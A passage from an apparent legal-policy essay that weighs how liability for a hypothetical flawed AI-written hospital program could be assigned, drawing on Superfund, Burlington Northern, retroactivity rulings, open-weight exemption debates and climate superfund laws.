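| The firm's model wrote the faulty code | Version history and saved requests | The firm |
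| The firm's model came from the developer's | Download records or a test of descent | The firm |
| The flaw existed before fine-tuning | A comparison of the two models | Anyone with both copies |
| Reasonable care would have prevented the harm | Test results from 2026 | The developer |

American law already imposes such duties in other industries. Ramakrishnan cites the Toxic Substances Control Act, under which a federal agency can require companies to test chemicals, report on them and keep records. He finds no comparable regime for AI development. A modest rule could require developers to keep each released version, its test results and its training order, and require firms that sell safety-critical software to record which model wrote which code. Both would have to keep these records for as long as claims remain possible. In the test case, a five-year retention rule would have let the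 firm destroy its 2029 records in 2034, two years before anyone knew they mattered.

Keeping every conversation with a hosted model for ten years would be much harder to justify. Those logs contain medical questions, business secrets and other private information, and thieves could steal them. Long retention is easier to justify for code used in a hospital than for ordinary chats, and the hospital's supplier can keep those records without the developer storing everyone else's.

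A duty to keep records needs a penalty for breaking it, such as shifting the burden of proof to the company. The European Union's new product liability rules include a similar presumption against defendants who fail to disclose evidence. California's courts have also shifted the burden based on fault. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), the court made a hotel disprove causation after drownings in its pool, which had no lifeguard. Ramakrishnan notes that the court relied partly on how culpable the hotel was compared with the victims.

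Sindell's lawyers cited *Haft*, but the Supreme Court of California distinguished it because the passage of time, more than the drug companies' failure to warn, had made the manufacturer impossible to identify. A developer that deleted logs it was legally required to keep would be closer to the hotel in *Haft*, while an open-weight developer that never had any logs would be closer to the drug companies. The patients could reply that the open-weight developer contributed to the lack of proof by choosing a form of release that left no records. The *Sindell* majority thought the drug companies had contributed in a similar way by selling a drug with delayed effects.

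Richardson had warned that shifting the burden would guarantee victory for the claimants, because the drug companies couldn't disprove causation either. An AI developer has a better chance of doing so, because it can test its old weights and show that they rarely produce the flaw, or compare them with the firm's model and show that the two are unrelated. Once the patients had shown that the firm used the developer's model, a court could therefore reasonably require the developer to prove that the flaw did not exist before fine-tuning. If the tests showed that the original model and the fine-tuning had each contributed to the error rate, the court would still have to divide the loss between the two companies.

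## How Superfund divides responsibility, and who would answer for model weights

American lawmakers have already had to divide a loss among companies that contributed to it years earlier. In the 1970s, industrial chemicals poisoned the groundwater at Love Canal in New York, residents complained of illness, and the president declared an emergency. The Superfund law of 1980 was a response to that disaster, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Toxic Superfund Cleanups Decline To More Than 30-Year Low*. The law is a useful comparison for AI models because it assigns responsibility along a chain of parties, from the company that produced the waste to the land's current owner.

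### The four classes of responsible party

Section 107 of the act, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, makes four classes of party liable when a hazardous substance escapes from a site or threatens to: the site's current owners and operators, those who owned or operated it at the time of disposal, those who arranged for the disposal, and transporters who chose the site.

Suppose a paint factory hired a haulier in 1965 to get rid of drums of solvent, and the haulier picked the dump. The dump's owner later sold the land, which now belongs to a supermarket chain. If solvent leaks into the groundwater, the factory, the haulier, the former owner and the supermarket chain may all have to pay, even though the dumping took place before the Superfund law existed.

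Superfund liability is strict, so a party cannot escape it by showing that it was careful or followed its industry's standards, as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains in *Superfund Liability*. On causation, the EPA says the government must show that waste of the same type as the party's was at the leaking site, but not that the party's own waste leaked. If nobody can separate the harm that different parties caused, liability is joint and several, so the agency can demand the whole cost from any one of them.

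Superfund allows few defences. A party can escape liability if it proves that an act of God, an act of war or a third party was the sole cause of the release. To blame a third party, it must also show that it handled the substance with due care and took precautions against what the third party might foreseeably do. This third-party defence is generally unavailable if the third party's act was connected with a contract between the two. The paint factory could not blame its haulier, for example, but a landowner might be able to blame a stranger who dumped drums on the land at night.

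Companies can agree among themselves who will bear the cost, but the agreement does not release any of them from liability to the government. If lawmakers copied this rule for AI, a developer could not avoid liability just by publishing its weights under a licence that made users responsible for everything.

Under Superfund, the responsible parties pay for cleanup, damage to natural resources and certain health studies, but not for people's injuries. A neighbour who falls ill has to sue under state law, which is why the time limits in the CTS case mattered so much. A direct copy of Superfund would therefore give the patients in the test case nothing, so a legislature would have to add compensation for injury.

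### Cleaning up first and dividing the cost later

According to slides from the Environmental Law Institute, the EPA can clean up a site with Superfund money and then sue the responsible parties, or it can order them to do the work. A party that disobeys an order without good reason risks punitive damages of up to three times what the fund had to spend as a result. Through fiscal year 2007, 80% of the EPA's completed enforcement actions ended in agreements with responsible parties, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

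A party that has paid for a clean-up can bring a contribution suit to recover part of the cost from other responsible parties. The court divides the cost using whatever factors it considers fair, which might include how careful each party was and how much it cooperated.

Congress set up a trust fund to pay for cleanup at sites where the responsible parties cannot be found or cannot afford it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Special taxes supported the fund until the end of 1995, and Congress began to reinstate them in 2021. The taxes raised $1.44 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to GAO (2025).

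Unlike ordinary lawsuits, this order of events lets work on an urgent danger start before anyone has settled who is to blame. In the test case, an unknown number of other programs still lack the same check when the researcher makes the discovery in 2036. Superfund suits the task of repairing them much better than it suits the patients' claims. A public agency could pay programmers to find and repair the ones in hospitals, then recover the cost from the companies responsible.

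### *Burlington Northern* and the 9% share

Brown & Bryant, which distributed farm chemicals, opened in Arvin, California, in 1960. In 1975 it expanded onto a neighbouring plot leased from two railroad companies. Its tanks and trucks leaked for years, and by 1989 it was insolvent. California and the EPA had spent more than $8 million on the site by 1998. They sued the railroads, which owned part of the land, and Shell, which had sold Brown & Bryant a pesticide called D-D.

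The trial judge found that the railroads were liable but declined to charge them for the whole site. Their plot made up 19% of its area, and Brown & Bryant had leased it for 45% of the time the business operated. The judge also found that only two of the three chemicals spilled there had needed cleaning up, and that those two accounted for about two-thirds of the site's contamination:

0.19 × 0.45 × 0.66 ≈ 0.06

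The trial judge raised the railroads' share by half to allow for error, which brought it to 9%. The appeals court thought the evidence too rough to divide the liability and held the railroads and Shell jointly and severally liable for the full cleanup cost.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision eight to one in *Burlington Northern & Santa Fe Railway Co. v. United States* (2009). Justice Stevens wrote that a defendant who wants to pay only a share must prove a reasonable basis for dividing the harm, and that the judge's estimates were good enough. The two-thirds figure had the weakest support, but leaving out both that figure and the margin for error still gives a share of about 9%.

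The ruling shifted most of the loss from the railroads to the two governments. The railroads owed 9 per cent of the $8 million, or $720,000, and the governments had nobody to charge for most of the rest because Brown & Bryant was insolvent and Shell had been cleared. Under joint and several liability, the railroads would have paid the full $8 million, although spills on their plot contributed no more than a tenth of the contamination.

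In this kind of division, a defendant pays less only if the evidence shows that it caused a separable part of the harm. Courts do not consider fairness until later, in contribution suits between parties that are each liable for the whole. The difference matters a great deal to claimants, because if the harm is divided at the start, they cannot recover the share of a company that has closed, as happens under the *Brown* rule for DES.

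The Court also cleared Shell. The government argued that Shell had "arranged for" disposal because it knew that some D-D would spill whenever tanker trucks delivered it. Stevens answered that a company arranges for disposal only if it intends disposal, so knowing that spills continued was not enough to make Shell liable. Shell had meant to sell a useful pesticide, and it had given distributors safety manuals and discounts for improving their equipment.

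Justice Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Shell had substantial control over the deliveries and did not merely know about the spills. Shell had originally delivered the pesticide in drums, which did not leak in transit, but switched to bulk deliveries because they were cheaper. It also specified the equipment for transferring the chemical.

### The clean-up record

By the end of fiscal year 2025, the EPA had 1,343 sites on its list of the worst sites and had removed another 459 after clean-up, according to its *Superfund Remedial Annual Accomplishments Metrics Fiscal Year 2025*. About a quarter of the sites ever listed had left the list in 45 years. The agency removed only one whole site in fiscal year 2025, though it removed six more on a single day in August 2026, according to NGWA's *EPA finalizes deletion of six full sites and two partial sites* (2026).

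The programme looks better on less demanding measures than removal. The EPA had brought human exposure under control at 1,505 sites by 2025. GAO found that construction was complete at about 70% of nonfederal listed sites by fiscal year 2007. But construction can count as complete once a treatment plant is built, for example, even if the plant must then run for years before the groundwater is clean.

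Since 1980, responsible parties and other private parties have committed about $52.5 billion, including $44.2 billion for clean-up and $8.3 billion to reimburse the EPA, according to EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025*. Some of these commitments are for future work, so the total cannot be compared directly with what the government has spent.

Responsible parties led 20 of the 69 construction projects that started in fiscal year 2025, the government led 27, and the other 22 were at federal facilities. Responsible parties led about 43% of the projects outside federal facilities, which gives a rough idea of the split. Money from earlier settlements can help pay for the projects the government leads.

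The system also depends on an agency with enough staff to find defendants and negotiate with them. Former officials and lawmakers warned in 2026 that cuts were starting to affect how the EPA pursues polluters, according to Inside Climate News' *New Jersey Leads the Nation in Superfund Sites*. Gomez (2025) told the Senate in *Testimony* that annual appropriations fell from about $2.6 billion in fiscal year 1999 to $537 million in 2024. They fell partly because the revived taxes now provide some of the money.

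### What it costs to argue about responsibility

Making many parties liable also gives them more reasons to fight over liability. The research organisation RAND measured the "transaction costs" of Superfund, meaning roughly what parties spend on settling who is liable rather than on investigating and cleaning up. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992) studied insurers and very large companies. *Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites* (Dixon, Drezner and Hammitt, 1993) then surveyed 108 smaller firms about their spending from 1981 to 1991.

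| Firm's annual revenue | Transaction costs as a share of its Superfund spending |
|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 60% |
| $100 million to $1 billion | 15% |
| $1 billion to $20 billion | 19% |
| Over $20 billion (five firms, 1984 to 1989) | 19% |

Dixon and colleagues concluded that small firms did so badly mainly because they tended to have small shares of the waste, rather than because of their size. Firms with small shares spent proportionately more on transaction costs. A company that sent three drums to a dump still needs a lawyer, who may charge more than it costs to remove the drums.

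Transaction costs made up an estimated 32% of spending by all private parties at the 18 sites (90% confidence interval: 20% to 44%). *Fixing Superfund* (Dixon, 1994) reports that insurers spent 88% of their outlays between 1986 and 1989 on transaction costs, much of it in disputes with the companies they insured. Combining the two groups, Dixon estimated that 36% of the $11.3 billion the private sector had spent by 1991, or about $4 billion, had not gone towards clean-up.

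At the 18 sites, the proportion was 51% before the first full investigation of a site began and 20% once construction had started. Dixon therefore expected a final figure between 23% and 31%. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated 27% in the 1990s, counting federal as well as private spending. According to GAO, litigation later declined because the EPA encouraged settlements, fewer new sites joined the list and the courts resolved several legal questions.

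These figures are more than thirty years old and come from a period when the meaning of the law was unsettled. They probably overstate the cost of Superfund today, but a new liability law for AI would start with the same uncertainty. It could also involve many more small defendants, since many of the people who have modified popular open models such as Qwen would be in the position of the company with three drums.

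### From a waste site to a model

If the hospital software in the test case is the contaminated site, each of Superfund's four classes has a rough counterpart.

| Superfund class | Closest counterpart | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Current owner or operator | Deployer (the hospital) | The hospital could not easily have inspected the code |
| Owner or operator at the time of disposal | Fine-tuner (the firm that built the software) | The firm also made and sold the product |
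| Party that arranged disposal | Original developer | The developer released something useful, as Shell did |
| Transporter that chose the site | Hosting site for downloads | The downloader chooses where the weights go |

The developer is the hardest party to fit into Superfund's classes. It resembles the factory that produced the waste, so a claimant would naturally want to start with it. But after *Burlington Northern*, the seller of a useful product does not become liable under Superfund just because it knows that buyers will spill some. A developer that publishes a model knowing that it sometimes writes insecure code could make much the same argument as Shell, especially if it also published advice on checking the code. A legislature that borrowed Superfund's classes without changing them might therefore make the hospital liable but not the developer.

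Ginsburg's emphasis on control would lead to a different result for hosted models, because their developer has more control over them than Shell had over the deliveries. An open-weight developer has less control, at least after publishing the weights.

Hosting sites and cloud providers are more like the railroads, which owned land that someone else contaminated. Strict liability for every model on a site with millions of files would probably end free hosting. A narrower rule could make a host liable if it kept offering a model after learning that the model was dangerous. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks that the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

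Superfund has no class for ordinary users. A person who asks a model for harmful code and uses it is closest to the stranger who dumps drums of waste at night. Most users are less culpable, but they can still be careless, such as by running a program without testing it. Lawfare notes that a negligence rule for AI developers extends naturally to people who use pretrained systems carelessly.

The comparison with Superfund works best as a description of the problem. Several parties contribute to the harm over many years, some of them go out of business, and the people harmed cannot reconstruct what happened. Superfund spares claimants much of that reconstruction by defining liable parties in broad classes. The comparison is weaker for the thing that causes the harm.

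Waste stays at a site or spreads from it slowly, so the EPA can list the site, fence it off and dig up the soil. Model weights have no single location, so harm could keep appearing in new places as long as people used the model, and the developer could not estimate its eventual bill.

Chemicals are also easier to trace to a source than software flaws. Only certain businesses handle a given solvent, so finding it in the ground helps a court identify who left it there. Any model or programmer, however, can omit a permission check. If claimants only had to show a flaw of a type the model produces, nearly every developer of a coding model would be liable for nearly every insecure program.

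Responsibility for a faulty model is also harder to divide than responsibility for a plot of land. Suppose the patients lose $12 million and, as in the earlier example, fine-tuning doubled the model's error rate from 6% to 12%. A judge following *Burlington Northern* might charge the developer for half, or $6 million. But every spill at Arvin added to the pollution, whereas a single missing check let in the attackers. The error rates show how likely the flaw is to have come from the original model, not how much of the injury each company caused. A stricter judge could call the harm indivisible and make the developer pay all $12 million, then seek a fair share from the firm.

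The largest difference from waste is that society wants people to use models. Nobody needs waste to leak, so a law that made disposal extremely expensive would do little harm beyond the expense itself. Even Superfund is more lenient toward useful chemicals, and it does not let anyone recover clean-up costs that result from applying a registered pesticide. Ramakrishnan cites vaccines as a warning, because liability has probably driven some makers of valuable vaccines out of the market or reduced their output. He also expects strict liability to influence which customers AI companies serve. Many members of the public who use chatbots have mental health problems, so a company might sell only to businesses, even if both markets were otherwise equally profitable.

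Superfund's strictness is therefore hard to justify for models in general. Its procedure of repairing first and recovering the cost later is easier to justify, as is its rule that a defendant who wants to pay only part of the bill must supply the evidence for dividing it. An open-weight developer would find it hard to supply that evidence, but the patients have even less information.

### When someone else's act relieves the developer

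In an ordinary negligence case, the developer's best argument may be that the firm or the attackers were the real cause. A later act can "break the chain" of causation, depending mainly on how foreseeable it was and whether the developer had a duty to guard against it.

A third party's crime does not automatically free a careless defendant from liability. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which Ramakrishnan cites, the crime is no excuse if the risk of it is what made the defendant's conduct careless. He also cites *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's highest court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it to kill people. By the same reasoning, a developer could be liable for failing to protect the weights of a very dangerous model from thieves. Product liability would not apply to that failure, because the developer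 has neither sold nor distributed the stolen copy.

Most misuse involves more ordinary abilities. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the contents. He also imagines one that sends emails so efficiently that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. He thinks it implausible that either developer should be liable merely for making the crime possible. Courts have taken a similar view of car dealers, who have no duty to check that customers hold a driving licence, even though some will foreseeably drive badly.

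The anthrax and car cases differ in how much harm a crime could do and how much legitimate use a precaution would hinder. A model that can design a new pathogen is closer to the anthrax, and one that drafts emails is closer to the car. Many useful abilities fall in between, such as finding security holes, which both attackers and defenders need to do.

Liability is also hard to assign when someone modifies a model after its release. In Ramakrishnan's example of a university that fine-tunes a model carelessly, the developer might still be liable if it had reason to expect that carelessness. An open-weight developer has no reason to distrust any one downloader, but with thousands of them it can be practically certain that some will be careless. A court could excuse the developer because it had no reason to distrust the downloader who caused the harm, or hold it liable because it could expect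 some downloaders to be careless.

Liability should depend more on what the modification did to the model. If fine-tuning introduced a new flaw, the developer's model should not count as the cause of the harm, unless the developer had left it unusually easy to damage. If fine-tuning removed a safeguard, the developer could usually have predicted that someone would do so, and the question is whether it was reasonable to publish a model that was dangerous without the safeguard. If the flaw was there from the start and fine-tuning did not change it, the developer cannot use the modification as a defence, although the firm that did the fine-tuning may still have to share the cost.

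The test case mostly fits that last possibility, because other companies' programs have the same flaw. The attackers do not break the chain of causation either. Permission checks exist to keep such people out, and omitting one was careless because it risked this kind of attack. The firm's failure to notice the flaw is probably also foreseeable, since reviewers miss things. But if the firm had discovered the missing check in 2030 and kept selling the software, a court would be much more willing to treat it as solely responsible.

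A statute modelled on Superfund's third-party defence could be harsher. The developer would have to show that it had no contract with the firm, and people who download open weights usually accept a licence. Superfund makes an exception for goods that travel by rail under a published tariff, where the railway offers everyone the same terms. An open licence also offers everyone the same terms, so lawmakers could reasonably exempt it too. Without an explicit exemption, the developer might lose the defence for harm caused by any downloader who accepted the licence.

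### Whether open release should be exempt

Some defenders of open models would settle these questions by exempting the models' developers from liability. Such an exemption would first have to define "open". *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) proposes the term "open spectrum AI" because systems can be free and public to different degrees. For instance, a company might publish a model's weights but not its training data, or restrict how people may use the weights. For harm that surfaces late, publishing the weights matters most. Publishing the training data may even help claimants trace a flaw.

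Current law already contains a partial exemption, because product liability applies only to commercial sellers and distributors. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer that releases a model without a commercial motive is almost certainly exempt. It is less clear whether a company is exempt if it gives a model away to increase demand for something else it sells, such as cloud computing. Under the Restatement (Third), free distribution is commercial if it is meant to promote other business. Two developers could therefore publish equally flawed models and face different rules because of their motives, which would make little sense to an injured patient.

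Negligence applies to both, unless a court decides on policy grounds that open-weight developers owe no duty. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) argues against such an exemption, tracing the idea to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from lawsuits. A hospital that treats the poor for free must still take reasonable care of them, and Choi thinks a company that donates a model to the public should also have to take reasonable care.

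In another article, *Tainted Source Code*, Choi compares donated software with donated food and blood. Under the common law, donors are as liable as they would be if they had charged for what they gave. Legislatures worried that this would discourage donations, so they created safe harbours that give donors limited protection. This history suggests that lawmakers can encourage generosity without excusing every kind of carelessness. But a single donated model can go on causing harm for years, whereas a bad batch of soup makes a limited number of people ill and is then gone.

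Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also opposes a general exemption. He is a former in-house lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes open models. He finds little evidence that open models benefit society more than proprietary ones, and he doubts that they weaken the largest companies. He would protect only genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. But much of his legal argument concerns copyright, privacy and breach of contract. A developer can obey the law on all three and still publish a model that writes dangerous code, so his article only indirectly supports liability in a case like the patients'.

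Opponents argue that liability for other people's conduct would drive developers away from open release. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises efforts in California, New York, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Vermont to codify or extend developers' liability for misuse or modification of their models. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that liability should attach only to specific applications, not the underlying models. In the test case, that would make the firm liable but not the developer. Ramakrishnan considers a complete exemption for misuse and modification indefensible, though he accepts that courts may need to limit developers' duties.

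Open release has benefits that a developer cannot charge for. Independent researchers can examine the weights directly, which they usually cannot do with a hosted model, and smaller companies can compete without renting a large company's model. Ramakrishnan also lists effects that could be good or bad. Open American models might spread American technology and standards abroad, but hostile governments could use the same models to strengthen their armed forces.

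These benefits are better used to judge whether a developer took reasonable care than to justify immunity. A court deciding whether a release was negligent can weigh the public benefit against the danger and ask whether a safer form of release would have achieved much the same. One such form is structured access, in which trusted researchers and companies receive the full weights and everyone else uses a hosted version. A developer that published a modest coding model after careful testing would have a strong defence, while one that published a model capable of designing pathogens would have to explain why structured access was not enough.

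This approach depends on courts applying negligence rather than strict liability, and they probably will. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they regard AI as socially useful. Developers would still have to pay to defend themselves, which could deter a small research group even if it won every case. RAND's figures for small Superfund parties suggest this worry is serious.

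The R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* recommends "risk-tiered liability shields", which would vary protection by risk and could spare small groups from most lawsuits over low-risk models. But someone has to assign the tier at release. The model in the test case would probably have looked low-risk in January 2027, since nobody had yet used it to write hospital software. With a shield in place, the patients could sue only the firm and perhaps the hospital. If the firm had closed by 2036 and the hospital had reasonably relied on the firm, they might recover nothing.

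## Applying new liability rules to past releases

If existing law leaves the patients in the test case with nobody to sue, a legislature could pass a new law after the attack and apply it to the 2027 release. Congress did something similar in 1980 with Superfund, which made companies pay for waste they had dumped years before. American courts have mostly allowed such laws, within limits, but that doesn't settle whether the laws are fair.

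### Old acts under old and new rules

Liability is retroactive only if the rule is newer than the conduct, however late the claim comes. If a patient sues in 2036 under a negligence rule that already existed in January 2027, the developer may be surprised, but it could have looked up the rule before it published the weights. If the rule is newer than the conduct, it also matters whether the harm is over.

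| Situation | AI example | Is the liability retroactive? |
|---|---|---|
| Old rule, old act, late discovery | Patients sue in 2036 under the negligence law of 2027 | No |
| New rule, old act, continuing harm | A 2037 law makes the developer pay to repair programs that still contain the flaw | Partly: the release is past, but the danger is not |
| New rule, act and harm both past | A 2037 law makes the developer strictly liable for the injuries of March 2033 | Yes |

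A law passed in 2030 would be a borderline case because it would come after the release but three years before the attack. The developer could not undo the release, but it could still warn users.

Many new laws would not be retroactive for a hosted model, since the developer is still running it and can stop if it dislikes the new terms. A developer that has published its weights cannot stop others from running the model. Reviving an expired claim, as New York did for the drug DES, is a milder change than creating a new liability, because the drug companies' conduct had always been open to legal challenge and New York changed only the deadline for suing.

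### Why courts upheld Superfund

No provision of Superfund expressly covers waste dumped before 1980. Courts therefore had to decide whether Congress meant the law to cover that waste and whether the Constitution allowed it.

*United States v. Northeastern Pharmaceutical & Chemical Co.* (1986), known as *NEPACCO*, concerned a company that made a disinfectant at a Missouri factory. In 1971 its vice-president approved a plan to bury about 85 drums of waste, some of it containing dioxin, on a nearby farm. The company sold its assets in 1974, and the EPA learned of the drums from an anonymous tip in 1979.

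The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, inferred Congress's intention partly from the past-tense verbs in section 107, such as "owned", "arranged" and "accepted". To decide whether the act violated due process, the constitutional guarantee that protects people and companies from arbitrary laws, the court asked only whether Congress had a legitimate purpose and a rational way of pursuing it. It held that cleaning up abandoned sites was a legitimate purpose and that charging those who had created and profited from the sites was a rational way to pursue it. The court also held that the government could recover money it had spent before the act passed, and that the vice-president was personally liable for arranging the disposal.

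The companies in *United States v. Monsanto* (1988) were more sympathetic because they had paid a contractor to take their waste away. The contractor left more than 7,000 drums on a four-acre lot in South Carolina, where leaking chemicals caused an explosion in 1979. The Fourth Circuit accepted that this kind of disposal might have been technically legal at the time, but said the companies had profited from its low cost and could have foreseen that improper disposal would do enormous damage. The court also rejected the argument that Superfund violated the Constitution's ban on *ex post facto* laws, which punish people for acts that were legal when they did them. It considered paying for a clean-up to be reimbursement, not punishment.

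In both cases the waste was still dangerous when Congress acted. Superfund therefore mostly concerns continuing harm, so the two rulings offer less support for a law about injuries that have already ended.

The EPA can still extend Superfund to old waste by adding substances to its list. In 2024 it added PFOA and PFOS, two long-lasting industrial chemicals, which exposed companies to liability for disposing of them decades earlier. The D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in August 2026, according to the law blog Gravel2Gavel. The court rejected challenges to the EPA's reading of the act, its procedure and its treatment of costs, so the ruling adds little on the constitutional question. A similar design could be useful for AI. If a legislature passed a general law early and let an agency add types of model or flaw later, developers would at least know at release that the list could grow.

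### The limits set by the Supreme Court

The Superfund rulings relied on *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining Co.* (1976), a more cautious Supreme Court decision. Congress had required coal companies to pay benefits to miners disabled by black lung disease, including men who had left the industry before the law passed. The companies objected that their past conduct had been lawful and that they had not fully known the danger.

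Justice Marshall wrote that a law is not invalid just because it upsets settled expectations, even if it creates a new liability for past acts. But a reason that justifies a rule for the future may not justify applying it to the past. The Court would have hesitated to justify the law by deterrence, since nobody can deter a past act, or by blame, since the companies might not have known of the danger. It upheld the law as a rational way to spread the cost of the disease to those who had profited from the miners' work, including the people who bought the coal.

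Unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, courts presume that a law does not attach new legal consequences to completed events. The Supreme Court applied this presumption in *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994). Barbara Landgraf left her job in 1986 after a co-worker sexually harassed her. While her lawsuit was on appeal, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which allowed victims to claim damages that had not been available before. The Court refused to apply the new remedy to her case. The harassment was already illegal when it happened, so the presumption covers even a law that only increases what a wrongdoer must pay.

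The Superfund rulings survived *Landgraf*. In 1996 a federal judge in Alabama held that Superfund did not cover dumping before 1980, but the Eleventh Circuit reversed that decision the following year. Legislators who want an AI law to cover past releases have to make that clear when they draft it. A clause in the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, attempts to do this.

Courts can strike down a retroactive liability law even when its wording is clear. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down part of a 1992 law that made former coal companies pay for retired miners' health care. Eastern had moved its coal business into a subsidiary in 1965 and sold the subsidiary in 1987. The government made Eastern responsible for more than 1,000 retirees, at an estimated total cost of $50 million to $100 million.

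Five of the nine justices thought this was unconstitutional, but for different reasons. Justice O'Connor and three others considered it a taking of property without compensation, because the law imposed a severe burden on a few companies that could not have anticipated it, and the burden was out of proportion to their past involvement. Justice Kennedy found that it violated due process but was not a taking, because the law did not single out any particular property. He distinguished the law from one requiring black lung benefits, which he considered a real, measurable cost of the employer's business. Justice Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, replied that Eastern had helped lead miners to expect lifetime care and had kept profiting from coal until the 1980s.

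No single line of reasoning in *Eastern* had five votes, so lower courts have been able to read the case narrowly, and appeals courts have continued to uphold Superfund. A developer's strongest argument against a retroactive AI law would be that the law makes it pay for harm to which it contributed little or nothing.

### Whether retroactive liability is fair

A retroactive liability law can be constitutional and still unfair. The case for such laws starts with the loss, which already exists, so if the company does not pay for it, victims or taxpayers will. This argument has been prominent since 2024, when Vermont and New York passed "climate superfund" laws that charge large fossil fuel companies for past emissions. *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (Drugmand, 2026) quotes a spokesman for New York's governor who said that taxpayers should not have to pay for damage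 that polluters cause. But the existence of a loss does not show who should bear it, and by itself is just as good a reason to tax everyone as to charge the company.

Another argument for retroactive liability is that the company profited from the activity. NRDC's *Climate Superfund Laws Defense Cases* argues that companies that share responsibility for creating pollution should share responsibility for cleaning it up. Profit is a good reason to charge a developer that sold access to a faulty model for years. It is a weaker reason if the developer gave the weights away and another company made money from the hospital software. The shareholders who collected the profits may also have sold their shares before the company has to pay.

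The remaining premise is that the company could foresee the risk. Someone who sees a danger to others and goes ahead anyway has less cause to complain about paying for it later. AI developers have issued public warnings, so they can hardly claim total surprise. But the plurality in *Eastern* was concerned with whether a company could foresee liability, which is different from foreseeing harm. A developer might say that legislatures had debated AI liability for years without changing the law, and that it took this as permission.

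The reliance argument is that companies choose their products and prices under the law as it stands and cannot renegotiate old sales when it changes. JD Supra's *22 AGs Challenge New York’s Climate Superfund Law* reports that the states that sued New York made a version of this argument when they objected to retroactive fines for lawful activity. One reply is that legislatures often upset plans, for example by changing taxes, and no company is entitled to assume the law will never change. This reply is more convincing if a 2037 law only shifted the burden of proving negligence, because the developer would have had a duty to take care all along. It is less convincing if the law imposed strict liability, because a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution would have to pay for harm it had never had a duty to prevent.

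A company also cannot go back and test a model more carefully, or insure against an event that has already happened. Supporters of retroactive liability can answer that the patients could not protect themselves either, since they could not inspect the hospital's code. That makes the loss unfair to the patients, but it is not a reason to charge a careful developer rather than the public. The objection is much weaker when the developer ignored a known flaw.

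Opponents also complain of selective blame. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Secures Victory Against New York's Retroactive Liability Law*, an executive accused the state of trying to punish "a small number of American energy producers" for global climate change. Drivers and airlines burned the fuel and benefited from it too. Similarly, an AI law that charged only the largest developers would spare the firms and users who had been careless with those developers' models. A threshold that exempts small parties is practical because they can otherwise spend more on lawyers than they owe, as they did under Superfund. But it is fair only if the large companies do not have to pay the small parties' shares.

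Together, these arguments support retroactive liability for a developer whose carelessness contributed to the harm. The case is much weaker against a careful developer, unless it made a great deal of money from the product that injured people.

### Frazier's AI Superfund

Legal scholar Kevin Frazier's *Building an AI Superfund* (2024) draws on Vermont's law to suggest that states could recover the public costs of AI harms from the companies that contributed most to them. If cyberattacks rose over five years and investigators could trace some of the rise to advances in AI, the developers behind those advances would pay part of what the state had spent on recovery. Frazier would also charge large companies that replaced workers with AI too quickly, to help pay for support and retraining.

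Frazier considers the objection that only the people who misuse a model should pay. He notes that carmakers are liable for defective cars, but not for accidents that drivers alone cause. He thinks a developer that cannot make its model resistant to seriously harmful misuse should not release it. The comparison with cars is loose, since a car is not defective just because a bank robber can use it to escape. It fits better when a model is unusually easy to misuse and the developer could have prevented this.

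His scheme need not be very retroactive. If a state passed it before the harm occurred, developers would know they might have to pay and could change their plans. Vermont's law, by contrast, covers emissions from 1995 to 2024. Frazier himself asked whether Vermont had punished companies for conduct that was legal at the time, and whether the law violated due process. Under *Monsanto*, a charge that only reimburses the state is probably not punishment, which partly answers his questions.

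He is more doubtful about dividing the bill among companies. He says it "may be easier than some think" because a few companies dominate the market, with Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accounting for 45 foundation models, which people can adapt to many uses. But he calls it a big assumption that anyone could trace a meaningful fraction of cyberattacks to AI. He concludes that the scheme would work only if the state could determine each company's share fairly and accurately, which he calls "a big if".

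His doubts are justified, because AI has no unit of harm comparable to a ton of carbon dioxide. Climate laws can count tons, and a ton from one company warms the planet as much as a ton from another. The sponsors of New York's law estimated that one coal company, Alpha, was responsible for 4.328 billion tons and would owe $68 million a year. For AI, market share is as poor a guide to harm as it would be in a lawsuit, and so is the number of models a company has released.

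Suppose a state spends $100 million recovering from cyberattacks, and experts estimate that AI contributed between 20% and 60% of the harm. One developer has half of all users but accounts for a tenth of the misuse. That developer could owe between $2 million and $30 million, depending on which estimate the state used and whether it divided the cost by users or by misuse. Experts would have to narrow that range considerably before the charge looked like compensation rather than a tax on large developers.

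The proposal covers only public spending, so the patients in the test case would still need a claim of their own, as they would under Superfund.

### The climate laws in court

Frazier advised policymakers to watch how Vermont's law fared. By late 2026, federal judges had struck down New York's version twice, while no court had yet ruled on Vermont's in early September.

New York's act set a total of $75 billion for climate adaptation projects. Companies were strictly liable for a share if more than a billion tons of emissions came from fossil fuels they had extracted or refined anywhere in the world between 2000 and 2024. Twenty-two states and several industry groups sued. In *West Virginia v. James*, Chief Judge Brenda Sannes of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York ruled for them on 31 August 2026, holding that federal law preempted, or overrode, the act.

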